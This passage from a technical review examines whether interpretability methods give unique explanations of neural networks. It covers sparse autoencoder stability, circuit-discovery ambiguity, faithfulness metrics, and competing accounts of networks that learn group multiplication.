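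The researchers also built new dictionaries from the items that reappeared most often across several runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries did, so a dictionary can be stable without losing accuracy. But a stable dictionary can still be wrong, because every run uses the same encoder and penalty. A concept that a TopK encoder cannot isolate would be missing from all 96 dictionaries.

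### Larger dictionaries

Changing the dictionary size is a more severe test than changing the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of features as unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down further). They trained autoencoders with eight dictionary sizes, from 768 to 98,304 items, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

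To test completeness, researchers inserted items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the item has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the item duplicates something already there. Between the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 items in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such items, one of which responded to the phrase "make sure", usually reduced the error, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

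Large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that the penalty can favour items for combinations of the network's features over items for the features themselves. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six directions at right angles to each other. A dictionary with six items can describe a blue square as one unit of blue plus one of square, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine items can have one for each combination, so the blue square needs √2 units of a single item, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary gets a lower penalty for the same accuracy, although the network has only six features.

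Leask and colleagues looked for such blends by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 items. It represented each direction as a combination of about four items from a new dictionary of 2,304. For example, it split an item for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with *E*. Given only descriptions of an item's components, a language model picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

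The components accounted for 55.47% of the variance in the original directions, so a good deal of "Einstein" remained unexplained. The second autoencoder is also biased toward short descriptions, as the first is. Even a perfect decomposition would not prove that the network lacks a unit for Einstein, because later layers might respond to the combination differently than to its parts. Leask and colleagues do not claim that there are no canonical units, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

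### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no features, so an autoencoder trained on it is a useful comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced all the weights with random numbers in some versions, and in another kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the other weights.

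They took 100 items from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each item from texts in which it was active. The model then used the description to judge which marked words in other texts had activated the item. If the descriptions are accurate, these judgements should be too. For the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of both similarly well. A control in which the same word got a different random embedding each time scored near chance. In the smallest networks, the trained version scored noticeably higher than the random ones.

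This is probably because the text has structure. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn an item for "percent" and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues checked how many different words activated each item. In trained networks, the items responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few words in every layer.

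So the trained networks did contain something extra, but the standard score did not detect it. Heap and colleagues' result means that a good description of a feature is not evidence that the network learned it, much as a high score with a non-linear alignment map was not evidence that an untrained network had an algorithm. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks.

### Explaining a substitute for the network

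A dictionary lists features at one layer without showing how some produce others. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic connected features by building a substitute for the network. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the network's MLPs instead of reproducing its own input. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs' outputs with these predictions produces a *replacement model*.

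The simplest measure of the match is how often the replacement network and the original rank the same next token first. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model, they agreed on about 50% of a varied set of texts. That is impressive for a network rebuilt from sparse features, but an explanation of the replacement would often explain a prediction the original didn't make.

The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement for each prompt. They run the original network and keep its attention patterns fixed. At each layer and token they add an error term *e* = *y* − *ŷ*, where *y* is the true MLP output and *ŷ* is the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is no evidence for the features, because the error term would produce it even if the transcoder always predicted zero.

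With the attention patterns fixed, features affect one another linearly, so the researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. They draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*, which leads from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The graph also includes the error terms as unexplained sources of influence. A better measure of a graph is therefore the share of influence on the output that passes through features rather than errors.

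Interventions on the original network provide another check. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the network answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step belongs to the original network. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of interventions on the original and on the replacement more generally, they found that the match got worse as the effects passed through more layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

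The design of the substitute also limits what a graph can show. A cross-layer feature can contribute to several later layers at once, and the transcoder is trained only to match the outputs, so it may reach in one step a result that the network computes in two. Fixing the attention patterns causes a more obvious omission. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph of that sentence would hold the changed attention fixed, so it would leave out the step that best explains why GPT-2 small answers "Mary".

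### When is there only one answer?

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that data determine the concepts behind them. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026), an explanation consists of how often each concept occurs and how concepts produce activations. The concepts are identifiable if any two explanations that fit the data and satisfy our assumptions differ only trivially, for example in how they number the concepts.

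Without further assumptions, activations may not be enough to identify the concepts that produce them. In one of Squires and Ravikumar's examples, an activation takes the value *u* half the time and *v* the other half. In one explanation, a concept *a* occurs three-quarters of the time and produces *u* with probability 2/3 and *v* otherwise, while a concept *b* occurs the remaining quarter and always produces *v*. The probability of *u* is then 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. In another, *c* and *d* each occur half the time, *c* always produces *u*, and *d* always produces *v*. Both explanations fit perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not help us choose between them. Yet when we see *v*, *a* and *b* are equally likely under the first explanation, while *d* is certain under the second.

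Their main theorem gives a way to determine how much ambiguity remains. Translating one set of concepts into another produces a rival explanation only if the translation respects both our assumption about the concepts and our assumption about how concepts produce activations. For example, if activations are linear mixtures of concepts, any reversible linear translation is still possible. If the concepts are also independent, and at most one has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the only linear translations left reorder, rescale or shift them. If the concepts are independent but all Gaussian, rotations remain possible too, so the data do not determine the directions.

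These theorems counter the claim that a unique set of features is impossible in principle, but each relies on assumptions of the kind that Lubana and colleagues dispute for language. The theorems also assume unlimited data and a perfect search. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to training that can stop at many local optima, which an identifiability theorem does not prevent.

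The conditions can be demanding even without these difficulties. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that a code with *k* active items is the only one with *k* or fewer if every pair of items in the dictionary has a cosine similarity smaller in size than 1/(2*k* − 1). Leask and colleagues' dictionary of 49,152 items had about 42 active at a time, so the limit would be 1/83, or about 0.012. Each layer's activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, and the Welch bound implies that some pair of 49,152 directions in that space must have a similarity of at least 0.036 in size, so the guarantee cannot apply to that dictionary. Donoho and Elad's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the right code might still be unique, but we would need another reason to think so.

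Investigators could better justify their assumptions about a network's internals if they could derive them from how the network was trained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* presents this as a hope for a future theory, which it proposes could support interpretability research. Bhalla and colleagues rely on an early result of this kind, a 2026 argument by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues that symmetries in the statistics of text lead networks to form curved representations. For instance, how often two months occur near each other in text might depend mainly on how far apart they are in the year, which would favour a circle. An investigator could then choose an encoder that can represent circles because training produces them, rather than because the results look neat. But the argument depends on knowing the relevant statistics, and nobody has worked out what shape they would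 imply for a concept such as deception.

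## Would another competent analyst find the same circuit?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn quite different dictionaries, and circuits may have a similar problem. A second analyst could study the same behaviour of the same network with accepted methods and still report different heads and connections. We can check this in a very small network by listing every explanation that passes the usual tests, but in a language model we can only repeat the search and compare the results.

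### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and one output. Some researchers explain a network by finding a circuit and then working out what its parts do, while others propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues used both approaches.

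To find circuits, the researchers ran parts of the network with everything else removed. The network's 18 connections alone allow 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 choices of what to keep. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Some may be minor variants of others, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another one.

They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every unit in it. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1). The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise the cut-off to 1.5. Both labels fit the activations, and the choice affects which gates we can assign to later units. Perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

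Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. We can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both", or as "only the first input, or only the second". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that could carry each algorithm's intermediate values. They accepted a mapping only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They found 159 such mappings, not counting narrower versions of other mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

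Larger networks had far more explanations. When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

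Training networks on more logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. A network that learns more tasks presumably has fewer spare units. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, but they are also enormous, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect is stronger in them.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. So the ambiguity isn't limited to tasks with only four possible inputs, like XOR. But those layers were as small as the XOR network, so this is weak evidence about language models.

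### How a circuit gets its score

Language models contain too many possible circuits to check them all, so researchers look for one with a good faithfulness score. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues (2024) call a circuit faithful if researchers can ablate every connection outside it without changing the network's behaviour on the task. A common score divides the circuit's performance by the whole network's, and Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87% on this measure. Some versions first subtract from both the performance that remains when everything is ablated.

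The score can exceed 1 if a circuit omits components that lower the model's preference for the answer, such as the negative name mover heads. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on details of the ablation that a reader might not notice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this for several published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored higher on sentences that introduce the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than on those that introduce it second. Its score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the average outputs for the ablation. Miller and colleagues needed only about four sentences to reproduce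 the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still pushes the network towards particular wrong names, whereas an average over many only removes the information.

The result also depends on whether the test keeps only the selected connections or everything that the selected components send out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two tests on the connections that their circuits had in common. Keeping everything raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the network. An analyst who used that test could report a circuit as excellent even though it fails when only the selected connections are kept.

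The type of ablation can determine whether a component seems to matter. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-choice questions about capital cities and picked out 12 MLP units that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random units to zero barely changed it. But replacing the original 12 units' activations with their values from other capital questions made almost no difference, because these units output nearly the same numbers for every question.

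An analyst who used zero ablation would include these units in a circuit for recalling capitals, and one who substituted values from other questions would leave them out. Both would have measured correctly. Zero ablation tests whether the network needs the units' output, while substitution tests whether that output has to match the question.

### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured the combined effect of such choices. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file a description of each system's "general logic". If a company used a circuit to describe that logic, a second analyst with the same network and software ought to arrive at a compatible description.

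Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis, which makes it harder to pick out favourable comparisons afterwards. The network was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to identify the indirect object. Mahale varied seven choices: the objective that guides the search, the type of ablation, the altered sentences that supply replacement values, the performance measure, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

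A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Two settings picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. If all nine possible claims had been equally common, the figure would have been about 88.9%. The two most common claims were "early layers, distributed", from 41.1% of the settings, and "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

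These two claims may be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other. According to Wang and colleagues, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the other one. The few most important connections could therefore be mainly in late layers, while most connections in a longer list from the same ranking are in early ones.

Mahale also removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of the same size, which avoids this problem. The claims about layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the search methods picked up something about the network.

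The 27.1% average combines very different cases. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections gave the same claim, but so did random circuits of those sizes, because that many connections touch every component. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, claims that included the size label differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. A person might be able to read the smaller of these circuits, so claims disagree most at the sizes where an explanation would be most useful.

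No single choice accounted for all the disagreement. Using the same performance measure reduced it most, but claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs. Changing the random sample of prompts had almost no effect.

Mahale proposes that a claim is fit for a regulatory filing only if at least 1 − α of the defensible settings produce it, where α is the regulator's tolerance. Even with α at 0.2, the most common claim would need a share of 80%, about twice what it had. An advantage of the test is that the regulator does not have to decide which settings are correct. However, it measures agreement, not truth. A vague enough claim would pass, and a company could raise a claim's share by listing many similar settings that favour it. Even without such intent, one of the four performance measures supplied 52% of Mahale's circuits, because the threshold excluded so many circuits from the other three.

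This is one preprint about one network and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the August 2026 version appeared.

### Different connections, same work?

Disagreement about connections matters less if the different circuits perform the same function, and Makou and colleagues argue that they often do. In their task, a language model is given a sequence of unrelated words, such as A B C D, and later given A B C again, which it should continue with D. They used five Pythia networks with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied how common the words were in the networks' training text.

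The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal changes the network's output by less than a threshold. They ran it three times for each of four word-frequency ranges and a mixed control, in networks of different sizes, which gave 75 circuits in total. In the largest network, two circuits for different frequency ranges shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either, and two circuits for the same range shared only 39%, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

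The team then tested the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one range by adding them to the common core. This improved performance on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on the connections' own range. The team calls this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialized but the connections help with all kinds of words. In every network except the smallest, the connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

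To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or looking up a memorized answer, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of the networks, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency much more convincing, though the difference between the two rules was large and the tests might miss subtler ones.

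The circuits were not completely interchangeable, however. In the largest network, circuits for common words got only 71.7% of the rarer words right, while circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of the common ones right. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

Mahale considered whether the GPT-2 circuits were also interchangeable and concluded that they were not. The two studies differ in several ways that affect the comparison. The figures for Pythia leave out the smallest network, which was bad at the task.

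| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 small | Four Pythia networks |
| What varied | Settings of the analysis | Frequency of the words, and repeated runs |
| Connections shared by two circuits | 4% (median) | 37% to 59% (averages) |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51% to 95%, depending on size | 88% to 96%, depending on the network |
| Examples that two circuits both got right or both got wrong | 60% | 78% to 93% |

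Part of the difference in overlap comes from circuit size. Even if a circuit of 10,000 connections contains every connection in a circuit of 10, the two share only 0.1% of their combined connections. Nearly a fifth of Mahale's pairs consist of one circuit of each size.

The last row of the table is also misleading, because accurate circuits agree often by chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

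κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement we would expect from unrelated errors. In this example, κ would be 0 if the circuits agreed on 82% of examples and 0.5 if they agreed on 91%.

Mahale found a κ of only 0.015 and concluded that the circuits work differently. But if circuits as accurate as those Makou and colleagues report made unrelated errors, they would still agree 79% to 92% of the time, almost exactly the agreement that Makou and colleagues found. By this measure, their circuits may be no more alike than Mahale's. Connections found with one kind of word also help with others, which is therefore better evidence that the circuits are interchangeable.

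A κ near zero is not strong evidence of different mechanisms either. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names. Two circuits with chance accuracy will have a κ near zero whatever their mechanisms, and a competent analyst would not report either one. The few errors that accurate circuits make may depend on which replacement values the ablation happened to use.

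We would have to compare the intermediate steps of two circuits to settle whether they work in the same way. Makou and colleagues swapped activations between inputs with common and rare words, and the network still performed almost perfectly. But they did this in the whole network rather than in the circuits, and in some networks the swap worked best in the last layer, where the activations presumably encode the answer itself, however the network computed it.

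The studies also differ in how well their methods find circuits. Mahale used methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients, which is much faster than testing each one. In Pythia networks above the smallest size, Makou and colleagues found that one such method recovered only 2% to 15% of the network's accuracy when limited to circuits as small as ACDC's. Hanna and colleagues had already shown that two gradient methods could both find circuits that overlapped heavily with a reference circuit, even though one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's. The degree of overlap alone therefore doesn't show whether two circuits perform alike or work the same way.

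### Looking for rivals on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits for the same task that differ as much as possible. Their method looks for a small set of connections that can do the task alone, then searches again with a penalty for reusing those connections. On the sentences about Mary and John, it found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name higher in every test.

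Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the network at the same time, but their results give a reason to doubt this. When they removed the smaller circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the larger circuit did the task independently in the intact network, removing the smaller one should have reduced accuracy far less, unless both depend heavily on the 96 connections they share.

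The search might also assemble a circuit that the network does not use. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed that large networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well. Choosing which connections to keep can therefore be a form of training, and if a circuit can do a task alone, part of that ability may come from the search.

An extreme case is a circuit of three connections that prefers the correct name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 of layer 10, and from there to the output. If Chen and colleagues number the heads as Wang and colleagues did, that head is a negative name mover, which pushes against the correct name in the intact network. The circuit gives the head information about the words but nothing to determine where it attends, so it should attend equally to every position. It would then suppress "John",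 which appears twice, more than the correct name, "Mary", which appears once, leaving "Mary" ahead.

That would be a clever solution, but not the one GPT-2 normally uses. But this explanation does not account for everything. Removing any one of the three connections from the intact network made almost no difference, while removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%.

Yavuz looked for rival circuits within a group of units small enough to test every combination. The test questions had two steps. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar) requires first identifying the main character (Simba). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP units and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made "Simba" more likely than "Scar". Across three language models (Qwen3-1.7B,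 Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B), patching the chosen units produced the corresponding change in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random units never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few units were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and describes the study as pilot-scale.

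The size of the lead matters partly because the units' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of 12 units reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five units can reverse it, so an analyst could find two separate groups that each work. If the lead is 3, reversing it takes seven units, so any two groups that work must share some units. Whether a group of units looks unique therefore depends partly on how confident the network was, even when the units are the same.

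### What repeating the analysis can tell us

One response is to treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate and report how much it varies. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard develop this approach in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). Makou and colleagues cite it as showing that importance scores based on gradients vary a great deal from one input to another. They recommend running the search at least three times and keeping only the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their own study.

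Repeated runs show only the variation caused by what the analyst changes between them. In Mahale's study, holding the sample of prompts fixed reduced the disagreement between claims by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An analyst who repeated the search with new samples but kept every other setting would have seen very consistent results and missed nearly all the disagreement with analysts who chose other settings.

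Few analysts would think to vary some of these settings, such as the order in which ACDC goes through the heads of a layer. Chen and colleagues found that ACDC produces different circuits depending on this order. The heads are numbered arbitrarily, so no order is better than another, but by default the software uses the same one every time.

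## When two explanations of one network conflict, can evidence decide between them?

Two reports about a network can differ without contradicting each other. Yavuz's two kinds of ablation led to opposite conclusions about the same 12 units, but they tested different things, so both conclusions could be true.

Two explanations conflict only if some possible result fits one and not the other. To check this, we have to state the question each explanation answers, the inputs it covers and the interventions it involves. For example, one of the two algorithms for finding "Mary" strikes out the repeated name, and the second chooses the other position. They imply different results if we change the network's record of the position but not its record of the name. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both records affected the answer, so neither algorithm is exactly right.

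### Theories that fit the same evidence

Philosophers say evidence *underdetermines* the choice between theories when it fits more than one of them equally well. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem gave one reason this happens. A hypothesis leads to a prediction only when we add other assumptions, such as assumptions about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, a physicist can keep the hypothesis and reject one of the other assumptions.

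Some ties between theories seem permanent. Newton thought the centre of the solar system was at rest in absolute space. Van Fraassen pointed out in *The Scientific Image* that Newton's laws predict the same observations if the whole system drifts at any constant velocity, so no observation could tell us whether the centre is at rest. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that we can seldom be sure a tie is permanent, because what a theory predicts depends on what else we know and what we can measure, and both change.

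Neural networks should be a favourable case for Laudan and Leplin's argument, because researchers can already measure every activation and intervene in almost any way. But Duhem's problem remains. An explanation is much simpler than the network and rarely matches it exactly, so someone who wants to keep the explanation can blame a mismatch on noise, the type of ablation or the alignment map.

### Rearranging three objects

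One dispute concerns networks small enough to study completely. They learned to combine the elements of a *group*, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone.

Suppose three objects, numbered 1 to 3, sit at the corners of a triangle. There are six ways to rearrange them: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or move all three round in either direction (two ways). If we do rearrangement *y* and then rearrangement *x*, the combined result, written *xy*, is also one of the six. The task is to find *xy* given *x* and *y*.

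One method uses matrices. Each rearrangement is a flip or a turn of the triangle, so we can write it as a 2×2 matrix, and multiplying the matrices for *x* and *y* gives the matrix for *xy*. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a *representation* of the group, a different sense of the word from the ones used so far. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 if nothing moves, 0 for a flip and −1 for a turn. We can therefore multiply the matrices for *x*, *y* and the reverse of each candidate answer *z*, and choose the candidate that gives the highest trace. The correct candidate gives 2, because only its reverse undoes *xy* completely.

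Another method uses *cosets*. Two of the six rearrangements leave the object at corner 1 in place, two move it to corner 2, and two move it to corner 3. Each of these pairs is a coset, and we can pair the rearrangements in the same way for the objects at corners 2 and 3. If we know which pairs contain *xy*, we know where *xy* moves every object, and so which rearrangement it is.

### Two accounts of the same networks

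In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this task with several groups, mainly the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their main network has one hidden layer of 128 units. Each unit adds a number that depends on *x* to a number that depends on *y*, replaces a negative total with zero, and uses the result to raise or lower the scores of the 120 possible answers.

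They concluded that the network multiplies matrices and compares traces. Two of the group's representations accounted for almost all the variation in the numbers the units receive. The traces of these representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not make the network perform worse. They could also read the matrix for *xy* off the hidden layer. When they removed the directions that carried the main representation, the network did worse than guessing.

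Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but disagreed about how it works. They found that almost every unit receives nearly the same number for all the rearrangements in a coset, and concluded that the network finds the answer by ruling out cosets. They found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except for 1×1 matrices that record whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps.

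Much of the evidence for matrices fits both accounts. In the triangle, the trace is one less than the number of objects left in place. If a network scores each candidate by counting the cosets it shares with *xy*, its scores will follow the trace perfectly, even if the network never multiplies a matrix. The matrix that Chughtai and colleagues read off the hidden layer also fits both accounts, because the network evidently uses the information in it but could have obtained that information in another way.

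Stander and colleagues then designed interventions to test the coset account, and the results matched their predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where counting starts again at 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, the group's only cosets are single numbers and the whole group, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. The table gives average accuracies over 128 networks of each kind.

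| Intervention | Rearranging five objects | Adding modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers for *x* with those for *y* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had counted this drop in loss as evidence for cosets over matrices. It was only weak evidence for the coset account, because the loss also falls in networks that work differently, although a failure to lower the loss would have been strong evidence against the account.

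### An account that includes both

Wu and colleagues proposed a third account. We can see how it works by building a network of nine hidden units for the triangle. We give corners 1, 2 and 3 the "heights" 0, 1 and −1, and make one unit for each ordered pair of corners (*i*, *j*), including pairs such as (1, 1). Each unit does the following:

1. It takes the height of the corner from which *x* moves an object to *i*.
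2. It subtracts the height of the corner to which *y* moves the object at *j*.
3. It replaces a negative result with zero.
4. It lowers the score of every answer that moves the object at *j* to *i* by this result, and raises the score of every other answer by half as much.

If *xy* moves the object at *j* to *i*, the object passes through the same corner in steps 1 and 2. The heights cancel and the unit outputs zero, so no unit lowers the score of the correct answer. Summed over all nine units, the correct answer always scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0.5.

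The number each unit gets from *x* is the same for every rearrangement that brings the same object to *i*, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the entries in the matrix for *x*. Wu and colleagues proved that any input with both properties gives the heights of a set of points that the matrices only move onto one another, like the corners of the triangle. Each earlier team had therefore found a real property of the individual units, but neither had fully explained how the units combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out in general how ReLU units could multiply matrices, and many choices of numbers that are constant on cosets would give wrong answers.

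Two of the representations for five objects use 4×4 matrices, and the new account also explains why networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the other, so a complete set of pairs needs 25 units for the first and 100 for the second. Chughtai and colleagues had not been able to explain these frequencies, but they had already published them, so this was not an advance prediction.

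More recent theory supports part of the matrix account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives that, in networks that use a polynomial instead of ReLU, each unit settles during training on a single irreducible representation (one that does not split into smaller ones). *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) investigates whether networks discover these representations for any finite group. Both properties of the units were real, but choosing between the two original accounts would have missed the better one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this is a common danger in science, because evidence can only favour a theory over rivals that someone has thought of.

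### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about the network's accuracy, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher writes a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a percentage that the network's accuracy cannot be below, even if the explanation is false. A verifier that always returns 0% is correct but useless, while one that tries every input finds the exact accuracy but takes a long time. A good explanation should let the verifier prove a high percentage with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards explanations for being both accurate and simple.

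Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Trying every input proved an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of their explanation took only about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still guaranteed 95.31%. A shorter proof of 2<sup>21</sup> operations guaranteed 70.2%.

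For the group networks, the verifier builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealized network, then the most that any of the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. In our triangle network the lead is 1.5. If every score in a trained network is within 0.7 of the matching score in ours, the correct answer still leads by at least 0.1. The idealized network has the same lead for every pair of inputs, so the verifier needs to run it only once.

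Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to rearrange five objects. Their verifier proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. The average accuracy it guaranteed across all 100 networks was 50.4%, because it guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the rest. The verifier for the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

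When they inspected the 100 networks, 45 did not fit their own account. In some, different units used different heights, and in others some of the pairs were missing. All 100 networks had both properties the earlier teams had found, so checking for those properties alone would not have separated the 45 from the rest. The average guarantee for the 55 networks that did fit was 91.7%. The account fitted fewer networks for some other groups, and failed for 78% of those trained on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps.

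A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the verifier could not have proved it with so little computation unless the weights were close to what the explanation requires. A low guarantee is much weaker evidence against one because, as Duhem argued of failed predictions, the fault may lie in another assumption. A verifier has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, and Wu and colleagues admit that their verifier may have been needlessly pessimistic about cosets. Even a high guarantee doesn't rule out a rival explanation that would support an equally high one. It also applies only to the quantity the proof bounds. Wu and colleagues could not get meaningful bounds on the loss, which depends on how confident the network is as well as whether it is right.

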